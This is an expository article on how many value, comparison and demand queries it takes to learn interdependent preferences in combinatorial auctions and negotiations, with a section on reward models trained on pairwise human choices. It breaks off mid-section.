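# Value queries and comparison queries: how many answers it takes to learn interdependent preferences, and what this means for reward models

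## Two kinds of question and how their cost is counted

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone wants by asking them questions. That person may be a bidder in an auction, a party to a negotiation, a patient, or a rater (someone who judges an AI system's outputs to produce training data). The simplest approach is to ask about each feature of an option separately and add up the answers. This fails when preferences are interdependent, meaning that the value of one feature depends on which others come with it. The questioner then has to learn about combinations of features, and each added feature doubles the number of combinations.

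In the early 2000s, computer scientists and economists who studied auctions began to work out how many questions it takes to learn interdependent preferences. The results depend heavily on whether a question asks for a number ("what is this worth to you?") or only a choice ("which of these two is better?"). Developers of language models face a version of the same problem, because they usually train on choices.

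### Outcomes and interactions

An outcome is one complete option, such as a bundle of items, a contract or a response to a prompt. If n features describe it, each present or absent, there are 2^n possible outcomes. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (Robu and Klein, 2025) treats a contract between software agents as a string of n yes/no issues. A utility is a function that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that are better for a given person or agent.

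Shoes make the standard illustration of interdependence. A bidder, as Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004), in *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, observe, might pay a reasonable amount for a left and a right shoe together and very little for either alone. Suppose a single shoe is worth $2 and the pair $60. Let x₁ be 1 if the bidder gets the left shoe and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ do the same for the right shoe. The utility is then

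U = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 56x₁x₂

The term 56x₁x₂ is the interaction, the part of the utility that comes from features occurring together rather than from each one separately. Interactions can also be negative. For example, someone who needs one pair of shoes will value two pairs less than twice as much as one.

If features don't interact, eleven numbers describe any utility over ten features, one for each feature and one for the outcome that has none of them. If interactions of every size may occur, the 1,024 possible outcomes can have unrelated values, and describing the utility in general takes 1,024 numbers. The k-additive utilities, whose interactions involve at most k features, lie between these extremes. The shoe bidder's utility is 2-additive.

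### Values, comparisons and demands

In a value query, the questioner asks for the utility of one outcome, such as "How much would you pay for both shoes?", and the bidder answers "$60". In a comparison query, the questioner asks which of two outcomes is better, such as "Would you rather have both shoes or only the left one?" If the bidder answers "both", the questioner cannot tell whether the pair is worth thirty times as much as the single shoe or only a few cents more. Comparisons give only ordinal information (the ranking), while value queries give cardinal information, which also includes the sizes of the gaps. The questioner can therefore always work out a comparison from two value answers, but error-free comparisons are never enough to determine a value, however many the bidder answers.

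Auction researchers also use the demand query, in which the questioner sets a price for every item and asks which bundle the bidder would buy. If each shoe costs $20, the bidder buys both, since the pair is worth $20 more than it costs. At $40 a shoe, the bidder buys nothing. A correct answer requires the bidder to search through every possible bundle, but the query count doesn't include that work.

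*On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I* (Blumrosen and Nisan, 2005) shows that the answer to any value query can be found with a number of demand queries that grows polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem), but that answering a single demand query may take exponentially many value queries. The paper puts no limit on the computation a bidder may do before answering, which is a generous assumption if the bidder is a person. A count of questions therefore means little unless we also know which questions the method may use and how much work each answer takes.

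### What the answers are for

The number of questions needed also depends on the goal. A questioner may want to learn the whole utility, with a number for every outcome. They may want only to find the best outcome, which may leave most of the utility unknown. Or they may be content to predict which of two outcomes the person would choose, with only rare errors.

Finding the best outcome can take far fewer queries than learning all of a bidder's preferences. In an auction, the best outcome is a division of the items among the bidders, since a single bidder who can throw away unwanted items always does at least as well with all the items as with fewer. Imagine a collector who will pay $100 for a full set of ten items but no more than $50 for any nine of them, and a rival who will pay at most $50 for the whole set. The collector should get everything. Twelve value queries can establish this.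 Eleven ask the collector about the full set and each of the ten nine-item bundles, and one asks the rival about the full set. There is no need to learn the collector's values for the remaining thousand or so smaller bundles.

Blum and colleagues show a much larger gap with bidders who are satisfied by any bundle of at least a certain size, except for one secret bundle of exactly that size, which is worthless to them. With 20 items, identifying the secret bundle may take at least 167,960 value queries, but finding the best division between two such bidders takes fewer than ten. A binary search finds the size that the first bidder requires, and two or three more queries find two different bundles of that size that satisfy this bidder. Each of these bundles leaves a different set of items for the second bidder. At most one of those sets can be the second bidder's secret bundle, so one query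 to that bidder is enough to choose between them.

Preferences can be easy to predict even when the best outcome is hard to find. In another construction by Blum and colleagues, the items form a square grid. One bidder is satisfied by any complete row and the other by any complete column, and because every row crosses every column, no division satisfies both. A coin toss then labels each item heads or tails. The row bidder is now also satisfied by the set of all heads items, and the column bidder by the set of all tails items. Dividing the items this way satisfies both, but the questioner does not know how the coins fell.

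The hidden sets barely affect predictions of what either bidder thinks of a typical bundle, since a random bundle will hardly ever contain one, but finding the best division depends entirely on them. Any value query whose answer is not already obvious has at most a 1 in 2^√n chance of revealing something useful, so with 400 items the expected number of queries exceeds half a million. A model of someone's preferences can therefore be right about nearly every comparison and still miss the outcome that person would most want.

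### Counting questions and counting bits

Query complexity is the number of questions a method needs. Researchers usually count the worst case, which is the utility that requires the most questions. An average-case count instead assumes a probability distribution over utilities, so its usefulness depends on that distribution. Nisan and Segal (2006) note in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that a distribution that puts all its weight on a single case requires no questions. They also construct distributions under which the average number of questions still grows exponentially with the number of items, though they do not claim that these distributions are realistic.

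Communication complexity counts the bits that the parties must exchange to solve a problem, whatever questions they use. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, which links this count to the number of questions. Q such answers can form at most 2^Q different sequences, and since earlier answers determine each new question, the questioner can reach at most 2^Q conclusions. A problem with N possible conclusions therefore needs at least log₂ N yes/no questions. Erickson (2013), in the lecture notes *Lower Bounds*, draws this as a decision tree with questions as forks and conclusions as leaves. If each question allows k answers instead of two, the logarithm has base k.

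More generally, as Nisan and Segal put it, the number of queries is at least the communication complexity divided by the information in one query. The answer to a comparison carries one bit, so a lower bound in bits is also a lower bound on comparisons. The bound is weaker for value queries because each answer can carry more bits. In Blumrosen and Nisan, values are whole numbers from 0 to L, so each answer takes about t = log₂ L bits. With values in whole dollars up to about a million, t is 20, and a problem that requires 20,000 bits might in principle need only 1,000 value queries.

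Precision must be limited here, because someone free to send any real number could pack the values of many bundles into the decimals of one message. Nisan and Segal call this "smuggling" and rule it out by requiring that a small error in the message not drastically change its meaning.

The argument works in only one direction, because a problem that needs few bits may still need many questions of a particular kind. Erickson gives the example of finding the largest of N numbers. If any yes/no question is allowed, log₂ N questions are enough, because each answer can give one binary digit of the largest number's position in the list. If only comparisons between two of the numbers are allowed, it takes N − 1. Demand queries, though powerful, have the same limitation. Nisan and Segal (2005), in *Exponential communication inefficiency of demand queries*, constructed a two-bidder problem that can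 be solved with a number of bits proportional to the number of items, but that takes exponentially many demand queries to guarantee a better result than giving all the items to one bidder.

The number of questions needed can also depend on when they are chosen. Adaptive queries are chosen using earlier answers, as when someone guesses a number by repeatedly halving the range. The questions in a printed survey are all fixed in advance. Choosing questions adaptively saves a huge number of them for some problems and none for others.

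### An arbitrary utility over ten features

Ten binary features give 1,024 outcomes. Suppose that the utility can be any function without ties, and that the respondent answers truthfully and without mistakes. The worst-case counts are as follows.

| Goal | Value queries | Comparisons, adaptive | Comparisons, fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn every value | 1,024 | impossible | impossible |
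| Rank all outcomes | 1,024 | at least 8,770 | 523,776 |
| Find the best outcome | 1,024 | 1,023 | 523,776 |

Every goal takes the same number of value queries, and choosing each query based on earlier answers does not reduce that number. After answers about 1,023 outcomes, the value of the last one could still be anything, so it might be the best.

A knockout tournament finds the best of 1,024 outcomes in 1,023 comparisons. No method can guarantee fewer, because each comparison produces one loser and every outcome except the best must lose at least once. For this goal, asking for choices instead of numbers takes no extra questions.

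The minimum for a full ranking of 1,024 outcomes is 8,770 comparisons, because there are 1024! possible orders (1,024 × 1,023 × 1,022 and so on down to 1) and log₂(1024!) is slightly above 8,769. Merge sort, a standard method that sorts small groups and then combines them, needs at most 9,217 comparisons. According to Stober and Weiß (2022), in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*, merge sort comes within roughly half a comparison per item of this kind of bound. The bound is not always attainable. For 16 items it is 45, but Stober and Weiß showed by exhaustive computer search that the true minimum is 46.

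If the questioner has to choose every comparison in advance, the list must include all 523,776 pairs. Any two outcomes might turn out to be the top two, and only a direct comparison can show which of those is better.

At 20 bits per answer, however, 1,024 value queries collect 20,480 bits, more than twice what a full ranking by comparisons requires. Which kind of question is more efficient therefore depends partly on whether we want to limit the number of questions or the effort behind each answer. Putting a dollar value on a bundle is surely harder for most people than choosing between two bundles.

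### Training a reward model on pairs

Developers train a reward model on human judgements to give each response or behaviour a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual method for language models. A rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. In an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models, the question is who the president of South Africa is, and a response naming Cyril Ramaphosa is preferred to one naming Jacob Zuma. Developers then take a language model already trained on a large body of text and replace its final output layer with one that produces a single number, the reward r.

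To connect rewards with choices they usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the log odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in their rewards. For responses A and B to the same prompt,

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by maximising the average logarithm of this probability, where A is the response the rater picked. Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so adding 5 to every reward would change nothing, and the data cannot fix the zero point of the scale. Under this assumption, the frequency of "wrong" choices does provide information about the sizes of the gaps, which error-free comparisons lack.

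Reward models are trained to predict raters' choices. Developers then use the scores to train a policy, the system that writes the responses, to produce whatever scores highest. This second step is much closer to a search for the best outcome.

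## Auctions in which any bundle may have any value

In a combinatorial auction, a seller offers several items at once and bidders can bid on bundles of them. Governments sell radio spectrum this way because a phone company may need licences in several regions to build one network. One format, the combinatorial clock auction, raised over $20 billion in spectrum sales between 2012 and 2014, according to *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025). Researchers usually look for the division of items with the highest total value to the bidders, regardless of the seller's revenue.

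With n items there are 2^n − 1 non-empty bundles. The results below assume that extra items never make a bundle worth less, because a bidder can throw them away. Unless stated otherwise, they place no other restriction on the values. With 30 items, describing one bidder's preferences in full takes more than a billion numbers. Auction designers therefore proposed procedures that ask about a few bundles at a time and use the answers to decide which bundles matter. Nisan and Segal found that with two bidders, no procedure does better in the worst case than getting the complete list from one of them.

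### Every procedure reveals prices

Their proof starts from prices. Suppose company X needs two licences, which are worth $10 million together and nothing separately. Either licence is worth $6 million to company Y, which gains nothing from a second one. X should get both. No prices for the individual licences can confirm this, because each licence would have to cost at least $6 million to keep Y from wanting it, and X would not pay $12 million for the two.

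Prices do work if they apply to whole bundles and differ between bidders. Suppose the seller charges X $8 million for the pair and nothing for a single licence, and charges Y $6 million for any bundle. Then X does best with the pair, Y can do no better than buying nothing, and no other division brings the seller more money. Anyone who sees these prices, called supporting prices, can check that the division is the best one, because total value is the bidders' gains plus the seller's revenue, and no other division increases either.

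Nisan and Segal proved that any procedure that always finds the best division must also reveal supporting prices, meaning that an outsider could work them out from the record of questions and answers. This holds for every kind of question, even if the procedure never mentions a price and all the bidders are truthful. When the procedure stops, a range of utilities is still possible for each bidder, and the chosen division must be the best one for every combination of them. The outsider can set the price of each bundle, relative to the one the bidder receives, at the most extra value it might still have for that bidder. No bidder can then gain by switching bundles. If another division brought in more money at these prices, it would be better for some combination of the remaining utilities, and the procedure would have stopped too early.

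To count the prices, Nisan and Segal give the second bidder a utility that mirrors the first bidder's, which they call its dual. If v is the first bidder's utility, the dual values a bundle S at

v*(S) = v(all items) − v(all items not in S)

Every division now has the same total value, so the supporting prices must match the first bidder's values exactly. Since those values could be anything, the procedure must be able to reveal any list of 2^n − 1 numbers.

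Asking in several rounds doesn't avoid this bound. In an earlier draft, *The Communication Complexity of Efficient Allocation Problems*, Nisan and Segal (2002) imagine an all-knowing outsider who announces the entire exchange in advance and lets each bidder check its own part. The bound applies even to this checking, and finding the best division takes at least as much communication as checking it.

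### Counting the bits for two bidders

A whole-number version of the argument gives a bound in bits. Suppose two bidders divide four items, A, B, C and D. A bundle is worth 1 to a bidder if it satisfies them and 0 otherwise. Any bundle of three or more items satisfies a bidder, and no bundle of fewer than two does. The utilities differ only in which of the six two-item bundles are satisfactory, so there are 2^6 = 64 possible utilities. If the second bidder has the dual of the first bidder's utility, a pair satisfies the second bidder exactly when the other pair fails to satisfy the first. Every division then satisfies exactly one bidder.

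These 64 cases must all produce different transcripts, where a transcript is the full record of questions and answers. To see why, let v be the utility for which AB is the only satisfactory pair, and u the one for which no pair is satisfactory. Suppose that v paired with its dual and u paired with its dual gave the same transcript. Each bidder's answers depend only on that bidder's own utility and the transcript so far. Pairing v with u's dual, or u with v's dual, would therefore also give the same transcript and the same final division.

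After the swap, however, no division is right in both cases. When the first bidder has v and the second has the dual of u, the only division that satisfies both gives AB to the first and CD to the second. When the first has u and the second has the dual of v, that division satisfies neither, although giving everything to one bidder would satisfy that bidder. The original transcripts must therefore have differed. The same reasoning applies to any two of the 64 utilities.

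Producing 64 different transcripts takes at least 6 bits. For any even number n of items, the bound is the number of half-size bundles, n!/((n/2)!)². With 30 items that is 155,117,520 bits, which would take 67 days of nonstop typing at 200 keystrokes a minute. For 40 items, Nisan and Segal put the typing time at 164 years. The exact minimum is somewhat higher, since the argument ignores 0/1 utilities of other shapes. *Applications to auctions and linear programming* (Harsha and Balaji, 2011) derives a bound of the same order from set disjointness, the problem of checking whether two lists share an entry. That bound also covers procedures that make random choices.

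A value query in this example gets a one-bit answer, so 30 items may require 155 million value queries. Yes/no comparisons would require at least as many. The answer to a demand query names a bundle and can carry 30 bits, but at least 5 million demand queries would still be needed.

### Settling for less than the best

The same proof shows that guaranteeing more than half of the best total takes as much communication as finding the best division under these 0/1 utilities. In the two swapped cases the best totals are 2 and 1, and any single division gets half or less of the best total in at least one of them. An auctioneer can guarantee half with two value queries, by asking each bidder what all the items together are worth and giving everything to the one with the higher value. With 30 items, guaranteeing 51% takes at least 155 million bits.

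With b bidders, selling everything as one lot guarantees 1/b of the maximum total value. Nisan and Segal show that guaranteeing more than this also requires a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of items. Their bound is large only when there are many items. With three bidders, it passes a million bits at about 295 items.

Simple procedures can do better if there are many bidders. In Blumrosen and Nisan's procedure, the auctioneer repeatedly asks each remaining bidder for the bundle with the highest value per item, gives the top bidder that bundle, and removes both from the auction. At the end, the auctioneer checks whether giving everything to one bidder would be better. This takes polynomially many demand queries and guarantees at least 1/(4√n) of the best total. With 100 items the guarantee is 2.5%, which beats the guarantee from selling everything as a single lot only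 if there are more than 40 bidders. Polynomially many value queries cannot guarantee a share that shrinks more slowly than (log n)/n. For general preferences and truthful bidders, *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions in Graphs* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and colleagues, 2026) still gives the larger of 1/b and the order of 1/√n as the best possible guarantee with polynomial communication. These are worst-case guarantees, and a procedure may do far better in a particular auction.

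Nisan and Segal also studied submodular utilities, under which an item adds less and less value as the bundle it joins grows. This rules out complementary items such as shoes, which are worth more together, but finding the best division still takes exponential communication. With 30 items, guaranteeing more than 98.3% of the best total requires 155,117,519 bits, one fewer than before. A rough answer now takes much less communication. Giving out the items one at a time, each to the bidder who gains most from it at that point, achieves at least half the best total and requires only one number per bidder per item.

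Stronger restrictions make the problem easy. If the items are identical, so that only their number matters, the number of bits needed to reach any fixed percentage of the best total grows only with the logarithm of n. It also helps if items interact only within small groups, or if there are limits on which bidders want which items. In Christodoulou and colleagues' model, each item interests only two bidders, who are linked in a network. If the network has no loops, polynomial communication finds the best division, however complicated each bidder's preferences over the items that interest them.

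### Truthful answers

The discussion so far assumes that bidders answer truthfully, but a bidder may lie to pay less for a good bundle. An auctioneer can remove this incentive by charging each bidder the amount by which their presence lowers the total value the others receive. A bidder's net gain then equals the value their participation adds to the total, so if the others are truthful, a false answer can't increase that gain and may reduce it.

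To work out these charges, the auctioneer solves the problem again without each bidder in turn. Blum and colleagues point out that a polynomial number of queries remains polynomial after these repetitions. But the argument depends on finding the exact best division, and can fail when the auctioneer only approximates it. In *Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-truthful Combinatorial Auctions*, Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues studied two buyers for whom no bundle is worth more than the sum of its parts. If the buyers are honest, polynomial communication can guarantee 75% of the best possible total value. If the rules must also give buyers an incentive to be honest, any guarantee above about 74.6% requires exponential communication.

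### Dividing items without learning preferences

Blum and colleagues give another example in which learning preferences is much harder than dividing the items. There are n shoes, which form n/2 pairs. Any bundle that contains a matching pair satisfies the buyer. So does one secret bundle, which contains the left or right shoe from each pair, chosen by a separate coin toss for each. The questioner already knows the answer for any bundle that contains a matching pair. For any other bundle, the answer is yes only if it is exactly the secret one. Learning the utility therefore means searching through 2^(n/2) possibilities, which takes about half a million value queries on average for 40 shoes.

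Two such buyers are still easy to satisfy, because the first can get one matching pair and the second everything else, without the questioner having to learn the secret bundles. Blum and colleagues show that polynomially many value queries are enough even if the questioner doesn't know in advance which two-item bundles satisfy each buyer.

The shoe buyer has what learning theorists call monotone DNF preferences. A bidder with such preferences has a list of wanted bundles, each with a value, and any set of items is worth as much as the most valuable wanted bundle inside it. When all the wanted bundles are small, trying random divisions of the items works well. Suppose the best division gives each of two bidders a wanted bundle of five items. A random division sends all ten of those items to the right bidders with probability 1/1,024, however many other items there are, so a few thousand random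 divisions will very probably include one as good as the best.

Large wanted bundles can make the problem hard. In Blum and colleagues' grid, the hidden set of heads items contains about half of everything for sale. The example shows that monotone DNF preferences can require 2^Ω(√n) value queries, where the exponent grows at least in proportion to √n. Yet the row bidder could describe the hidden set in n bits, one for each item to say whether it belongs. For the 400-item grid, that is 400 bits instead of half a million value queries. This lower bound therefore comes from the form of the questions, unlike the one in Nisan and Segal's theorem, which comes from how much information the bidders hold.

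Knowing the bidders' preferences does not always make the best division easy to compute. *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries* (Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm, 2003) studies preferences built from sums, maximums and all-or-nothing conditions, with each item used once. A traveller who wants a flight and a hotel in the same place, and will take only one trip, has preferences like these. About n² value queries are enough to learn such preferences over n items. Finding the best division between two such bidders is still NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that solves every case efficiently.

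### What a demand query can do

If one of two bidders values each item independently of the others, the questioner can find the allocation with the highest total value using only n value queries and one demand query, whatever the other bidder's preferences are. Blum and colleagues credit this observation to Nisan. The questioner asks the first bidder what each of the n items is worth, then quotes those values to the second bidder as prices and asks which bundle they would buy. Each price is exactly what the first bidder loses by giving up that item, so the bundle that gives the second bidder the largest gain over its price also gives the highest total. With 30 items this takes 31 questions, although the second bidder may have a billion unrelated bundle values.

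Nisan and Segal's bound does not apply here because it requires a second bidder whose preferences mirror the first bidder's. The mirror image of a complicated utility is equally complicated, so it cannot be the utility of a bidder without interactions.

Value queries alone can be impractical in a similar case. Blumrosen and Nisan describe a bidder who values every bundle at $2 per item, except for one hidden bundle, containing half the items, that is worth $2 extra. The other bidder values every bundle at $2 per item plus $1. The best division gives the first bidder the hidden bundle. At a price just above $2 per item, that is the only bundle the first bidder would buy, so one demand query finds it. A value query reveals it only if the query is about that exact bundle, so with 30 items the search may take 155 million queries. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025) notes that value queries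 have the same weakness for many natural classes of preferences, under standard complexity assumptions.

The questioner can answer a value query with demand queries by adding the bundle's items one at a time. At each step, the questioner sets the prices of the items already added to zero and prices every other item except the new one too high for the bidder to buy. The questioner then uses binary search to find the price at which the bidder stops buying the new item. The sum of these prices is the value of the bundle. With 30 items and 20-bit values, this takes at most 600 demand queries.

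Even demand queries don't solve the grid problem efficiently. Whatever prices the questioner sets, the hidden set is so large that some complete row will almost always be cheaper, and the row bidder will ask for that row instead. With 400 items, the chance that a query reveals anything is at most about 1 in 50,000, and the expected number of queries is still about 25,000. Quoting prices for whole bundles would remove the difficulty, but the bidder would have to process a much more complicated price list.

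### Simulated auctions and the price of a comparison

In *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, Hudson and Sandholm (2002) measured how many questions an auction can save by choosing them carefully when the preferences aren't designed to be difficult. Their program keeps a lower and an upper limit on each bidder's value for each bundle. Each answer also tightens the limits on other bundles, since a bundle is worth at least as much as any smaller bundle it contains. The program stops when it can prove that one division of the items is the best. Hudson and Sandholm had no real data on complete preferences, so they drew each value at random from the range that earlier draws still allowed.

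When the program asked about random bundles, it needed almost all the possible queries. It needed far fewer when it asked only about bundles that the bidder might still receive in a best division of the items. With two bidders and ten items, it then needed an average of 361 value queries out of a possible 2,046, and the fraction fell as the number of items grew. But the number of possible queries grows exponentially with the number of items, so even a small fraction of them can be very large. As of 2006, Nisan and Segal knew of no simulation that had handled more than about a dozen items.

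Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, put a language model between the bidder and the auction so that the two could communicate in ordinary language. In their simulations, the best design reached a near-optimal division with a fifth of the queries that a classical learning method needed. This result is consistent with the lower bounds, which concern worst cases.

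Hudson and Sandholm also alternated value queries with comparisons, which they call order queries, and gave each comparison a tenth of the weight of a value query. For two bidders and ten items, the average weighted total fell about 10%, from 361 with value queries alone to 324. Because the program alternates, a total of 324 corresponds to roughly 295 questions of each kind, so the bidders answered about 590 questions instead of 361. If a comparison had more than about 22% of the weight of a value query, the mixture would have had the higher total. Hudson and Sandholm assumed the one-tenth weight and did not test how much effort either kind of question takes people.

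Comparisons saved more when bidders could give rough values and refine them only on request. With two bidders and eight items, adding comparisons to these value questions cut the average query total from 230 to 172, again counting each comparison as a tenth.

Comparisons alone cannot find the best division, however easy they are to answer. Nisan and Segal's paper on demand queries gives the simplest case, an auction of one item. Every bidder would rather have the item than not, so the bidders' rankings of their own outcomes don't show who values it most.

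## Negotiation over issues that interact in small groups

The auction bounds are so large because they allow each bundle's value to be unrelated to the values of the others. Preferences over contracts are rarely that complex. A tenant negotiating an office lease may want parking mainly if the lease also allows weekend access, but the value of either clause depends little on who repaints the walls. If at most k features interact at a time, for some fixed k (a k-additive utility), the number of value queries needed to learn the utility grows only about as fast as the kth power of the number of features.

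With k = 2, the utility of an outcome is

U = c + Σ aᵢxᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if not, and the second sum covers every pair of features. The constant c is the utility of the outcome with none of the features, aᵢ is what feature i adds by itself, and aᵢⱼ is the interaction between i and j. A 3-additive utility also has a term for every group of three, and so on.

### Working out the interactions from values

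Four value queries give the interaction of two features:

aᵢⱼ = U(both) − U(i alone) − U(j alone) + U(neither)

For the pair of shoes this is 60 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 56. In a 2-additive utility, the result doesn't depend on the other features, as long as all four questions hold them fixed. A questioner can therefore ask about four versions of a realistic lease, instead of a lease with only two clauses. If the result changes when the rest of the lease changes, some interaction must involve more than two clauses.

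Many pairs can share the same answers, since the calculation for every pair that includes parking uses the value of parking alone. With 20 features, the questioner makes 211 value queries: one about the outcome with no features, 20 about the outcomes with one feature and 190 about the outcomes with two. The answers determine all the coefficients, and adding the relevant ones gives the utility of any of the 1,048,576 outcomes. Fewer queries are never enough, because each answer gives one linear equation in the 211 unknown coefficients, and 210 equations always leave at least one combination of coefficients undetermined.

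Larger groups need a longer calculation of the same kind. To find the interaction of a group, the questioner takes the utility of every smaller group inside it as well as its own, and adds or subtracts each one depending on whether it leaves out an even or an odd number of members. This is the inclusion–exclusion rule, which Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues, in *Multiagent Resource Allocation in k-additive Domains*, use under the name Möbius inversion. A group of three takes eight values. The total number of value queries is the number of groups with at most k members, counting the empty one:

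| Largest interacting group | 20 features | 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no interactions) | 21 | 51 |
| 2 | 211 | 1,276 |
| 3 | 1,351 | 20,876 |
| 5 | 21,700 | 2,369,936 |
| No limit | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

Conitzer, Sandholm and Santi (2005), in *Combinatorial Auctions with K-Wise Dependent Valuations*, analysed auctions in these terms. If k is a constant, polynomially many value queries are enough to learn a bidder's preferences. If k grows with the number of items, however slowly, the number of queries needed eventually outgrows every polynomial. Suppose k is the base-2 logarithm of the number of items. With 16 items, groups of up to four can interact, and learning the preferences takes 2,517 queries. With 64 items, groups of up to six can interact, and it takes more than 83 million.

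These counts assume exact answers. If a bidder knows each value only to the nearest few dollars, errors build up as the questioner extrapolates from small bundles to large ones. Since the empty bundle is worth nothing, the questioner predicts the value of all 20 items from the 211 answers by adding the values of the 190 pairs and subtracting 18 times the value of each single item. An error of up to $1 in each answer can put the prediction off by up to $550. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of $1, the prediction's error has a standard deviation of about $82. Asking about larger bundles and solving for the coefficients can greatly reduce these errors without adding questions, but larger bundles may be harder for people to value.

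### Simple preferences with large interactions

A preference can be very simple and still not be k-additive for any small k. Take a company that needs one radio licence, doesn't care which, and gains nothing from a second. If a licence is worth 1 to the company and there are three for sale, its utility is

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃

With 20 licences, all 1,048,575 non-empty groups have non-zero coefficients. Chevaleyre and colleagues give a similar example, an agent who values any single item at 1 and every other bundle at 0.

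They also argue that leaving out the terms for the largest groups will often give a good approximation, because a large bundle is unlikely to bring much more benefit than its parts. This may well be true of many contracts, but it fails badly for the licence buyer. If we keep only the terms for single licences and pairs, the value of all 20 licences becomes 20 − 190 = −170 instead of 1.

The number of interactions can matter more than their size. Zinkevich and colleagues consider a bidder with a list of tasks, each of which needs a particular set of tools and is worth a fixed amount. For example, a drug company may need certain patents for each medicine. The questioner knows neither the tasks nor the tools they need. It first asks for the value of all the items together, then tries removing them one at a time, leaving an item out whenever the rest are still worth something. The remaining set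 would be worthless without any one of its items, so it must be exactly the set of tools for one task. The questioner subtracts that task's value from any later answer that includes it, and repeats the process until no value remains.

With 20 items and ten tasks, this search takes at most 201 value queries, even if each task needs ten items. A method that allowed for every interaction among up to ten items would need 616,666. But the search works only if all the terms are positive. If one item is worth $5 and a second item cancels that value, the two together are worth nothing, and the search stops before it finds either term.

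A questioner does not need to know in advance which kind of structure a bidder's preferences have. Santi, Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Towards a Characterization of Polynomial Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*, proved that if polynomially many value queries are enough to learn preferences in each of two classes, they are also enough when the bidder's preferences could be in either class. The questioner can run the method for each class and get two candidate utility functions, at least one of which is right. If they differ, asking the bidder to value a bundle on which they disagree shows which one is right.

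### The best contract can be hard to compute

Conitzer and colleagues also proved that finding the best way to divide the items is NP-hard once pairs of items can interact, even if the questioner already knows every bidder's preferences.

A contract with one demanding party is enough to show why. Suppose this party has a list of wishes, each of which mentions two clauses, and that its utility is the number of wishes that the contract grants. Each wish is a small 2-additive utility, worth 1 if the contract grants it and 0 otherwise:

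- "Include p or include q" is xₚ + x_q − xₚx_q.
- "Include p or leave out q" is 1 − x_q + xₚx_q.
- "Leave out p or leave out q" is 1 − xₚx_q.

The party's whole utility is the sum of these, so it is 2-additive too. But deciding whether some contract grants at least a given number of wishes is the maximum 2-satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Chevaleyre and colleagues also base their proof on this problem, although the coefficients they print are right only for wishes of the first kind. The problem is just as hard when the other party is indifferent to everything, so the difficulty doesn't come from a conflict of interest.

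One way around this problem is to start with any contract and improve it step by step. In 2003 Klein, Faratin and colleagues tested this with two agents, 100 yes/no issues and a mediator, a neutral party that proposes contracts to both sides. The mediator used simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse contract to avoid getting stuck.

Negotiation can get stuck even when items interact only in pairs. In an example from Chevaleyre and colleagues, the first agent places no value on any item. The second agent values item 1 at 1, but loses 1 for each other item it holds along with item 1. At the start, the first agent has item 1 and the second has all the rest, so the total utility is 0. The only division with a higher total gives item 1 to the second agent and everything else to the first. Raising the total requires every item to change hands at once, because any smaller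 exchange leaves it the same or lowers it.

### A mediator with a map of the interactions

Robu and Klein designed a mediator that always finds the contract with the highest total utility for two agents, provided it has correct information about which issues interact. It uses a utility graph, in which each issue is a point and a line joins two issues if they interact for either agent. When more than two issues interact as a group, a single line can join them all. The agents can pay each other, so they could switch from any contract to one with a higher total utility and split the gain.

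In their small example, a buyer and a seller negotiate over four items. Each item costs the seller 2, and the buyer's utility is

7x₁ + 5x₂ − 5x₁x₂ + 4x₂x₃ + 4x₂x₄

The printed formula has the term x₂x₃ twice. Replacing the second with x₂x₄ gives the total of 7 that Robu and Klein report for the best contract.

Every interaction here involves item 2. Once the mediator has fixed whether the buyer gets item 2, it can decide about each of the others separately:

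- Without item 2, item 1 adds 7 − 2 = 5, while items 3 and 4 cost 2 each and are useless to the buyer. The best total is 5.
- With item 2, that item itself adds 5 − 2 = 3, and items 3 and 4 add 4 − 2 = 2 each. Item 1 adds 7 − 5 − 2 = 0, so it makes no difference. The best total is 7.

The buyer should therefore get items 2, 3 and 4, with or without item 1.

Item 2 is a cut-set node, one of a set of nodes whose removal splits the graph into groups with no lines between them. The general procedure with value queries is as follows.

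1. A graph-partitioning program chooses a cut set C and splits the remaining issues into groups P₁ to Pₘ.
2. For every possible setting of the issues in C, the mediator goes through all the settings of each group in turn. It asks both agents for their values and keeps the setting with the highest sum.
3. For every setting of C, the mediator adds up the best results from all the groups. The setting with the highest total gives the best contract.

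The number of evaluations is

2^|C| × (2^|P₁| + … + 2^|Pₘ|)

where |C| and |Pᵢ| are the numbers of issues in the cut set and in each group. With 21 issues, one of which separates two groups of ten, the mediator needs 4,096 evaluations instead of 2,097,152. The saving comes from adding the costs of the groups where an exhaustive search multiplies them.

A value query asks for the value of a whole contract, so the mediator needs a way to find the value of one group of issues. It can set the issues in all the other groups to "no", then correct for the part of the contract it has counted more than once. It could instead ask about a few attributes at a time, as *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) proposes for a broader family of utilities, which are sums of functions of small, possibly overlapping groups of attributes.

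The mediator also has to choose the number of groups. Fewer groups means larger ones, and each issue added to a group doubles the work. More groups need a larger cut set, and each issue added to that set also doubles the work. In Robu and Klein's tests with 1,000 issues, about 40 groups of around 25 issues each required the least work.

They then compared three types of randomly generated graph, each with 50 issues and 50 links between pairs:

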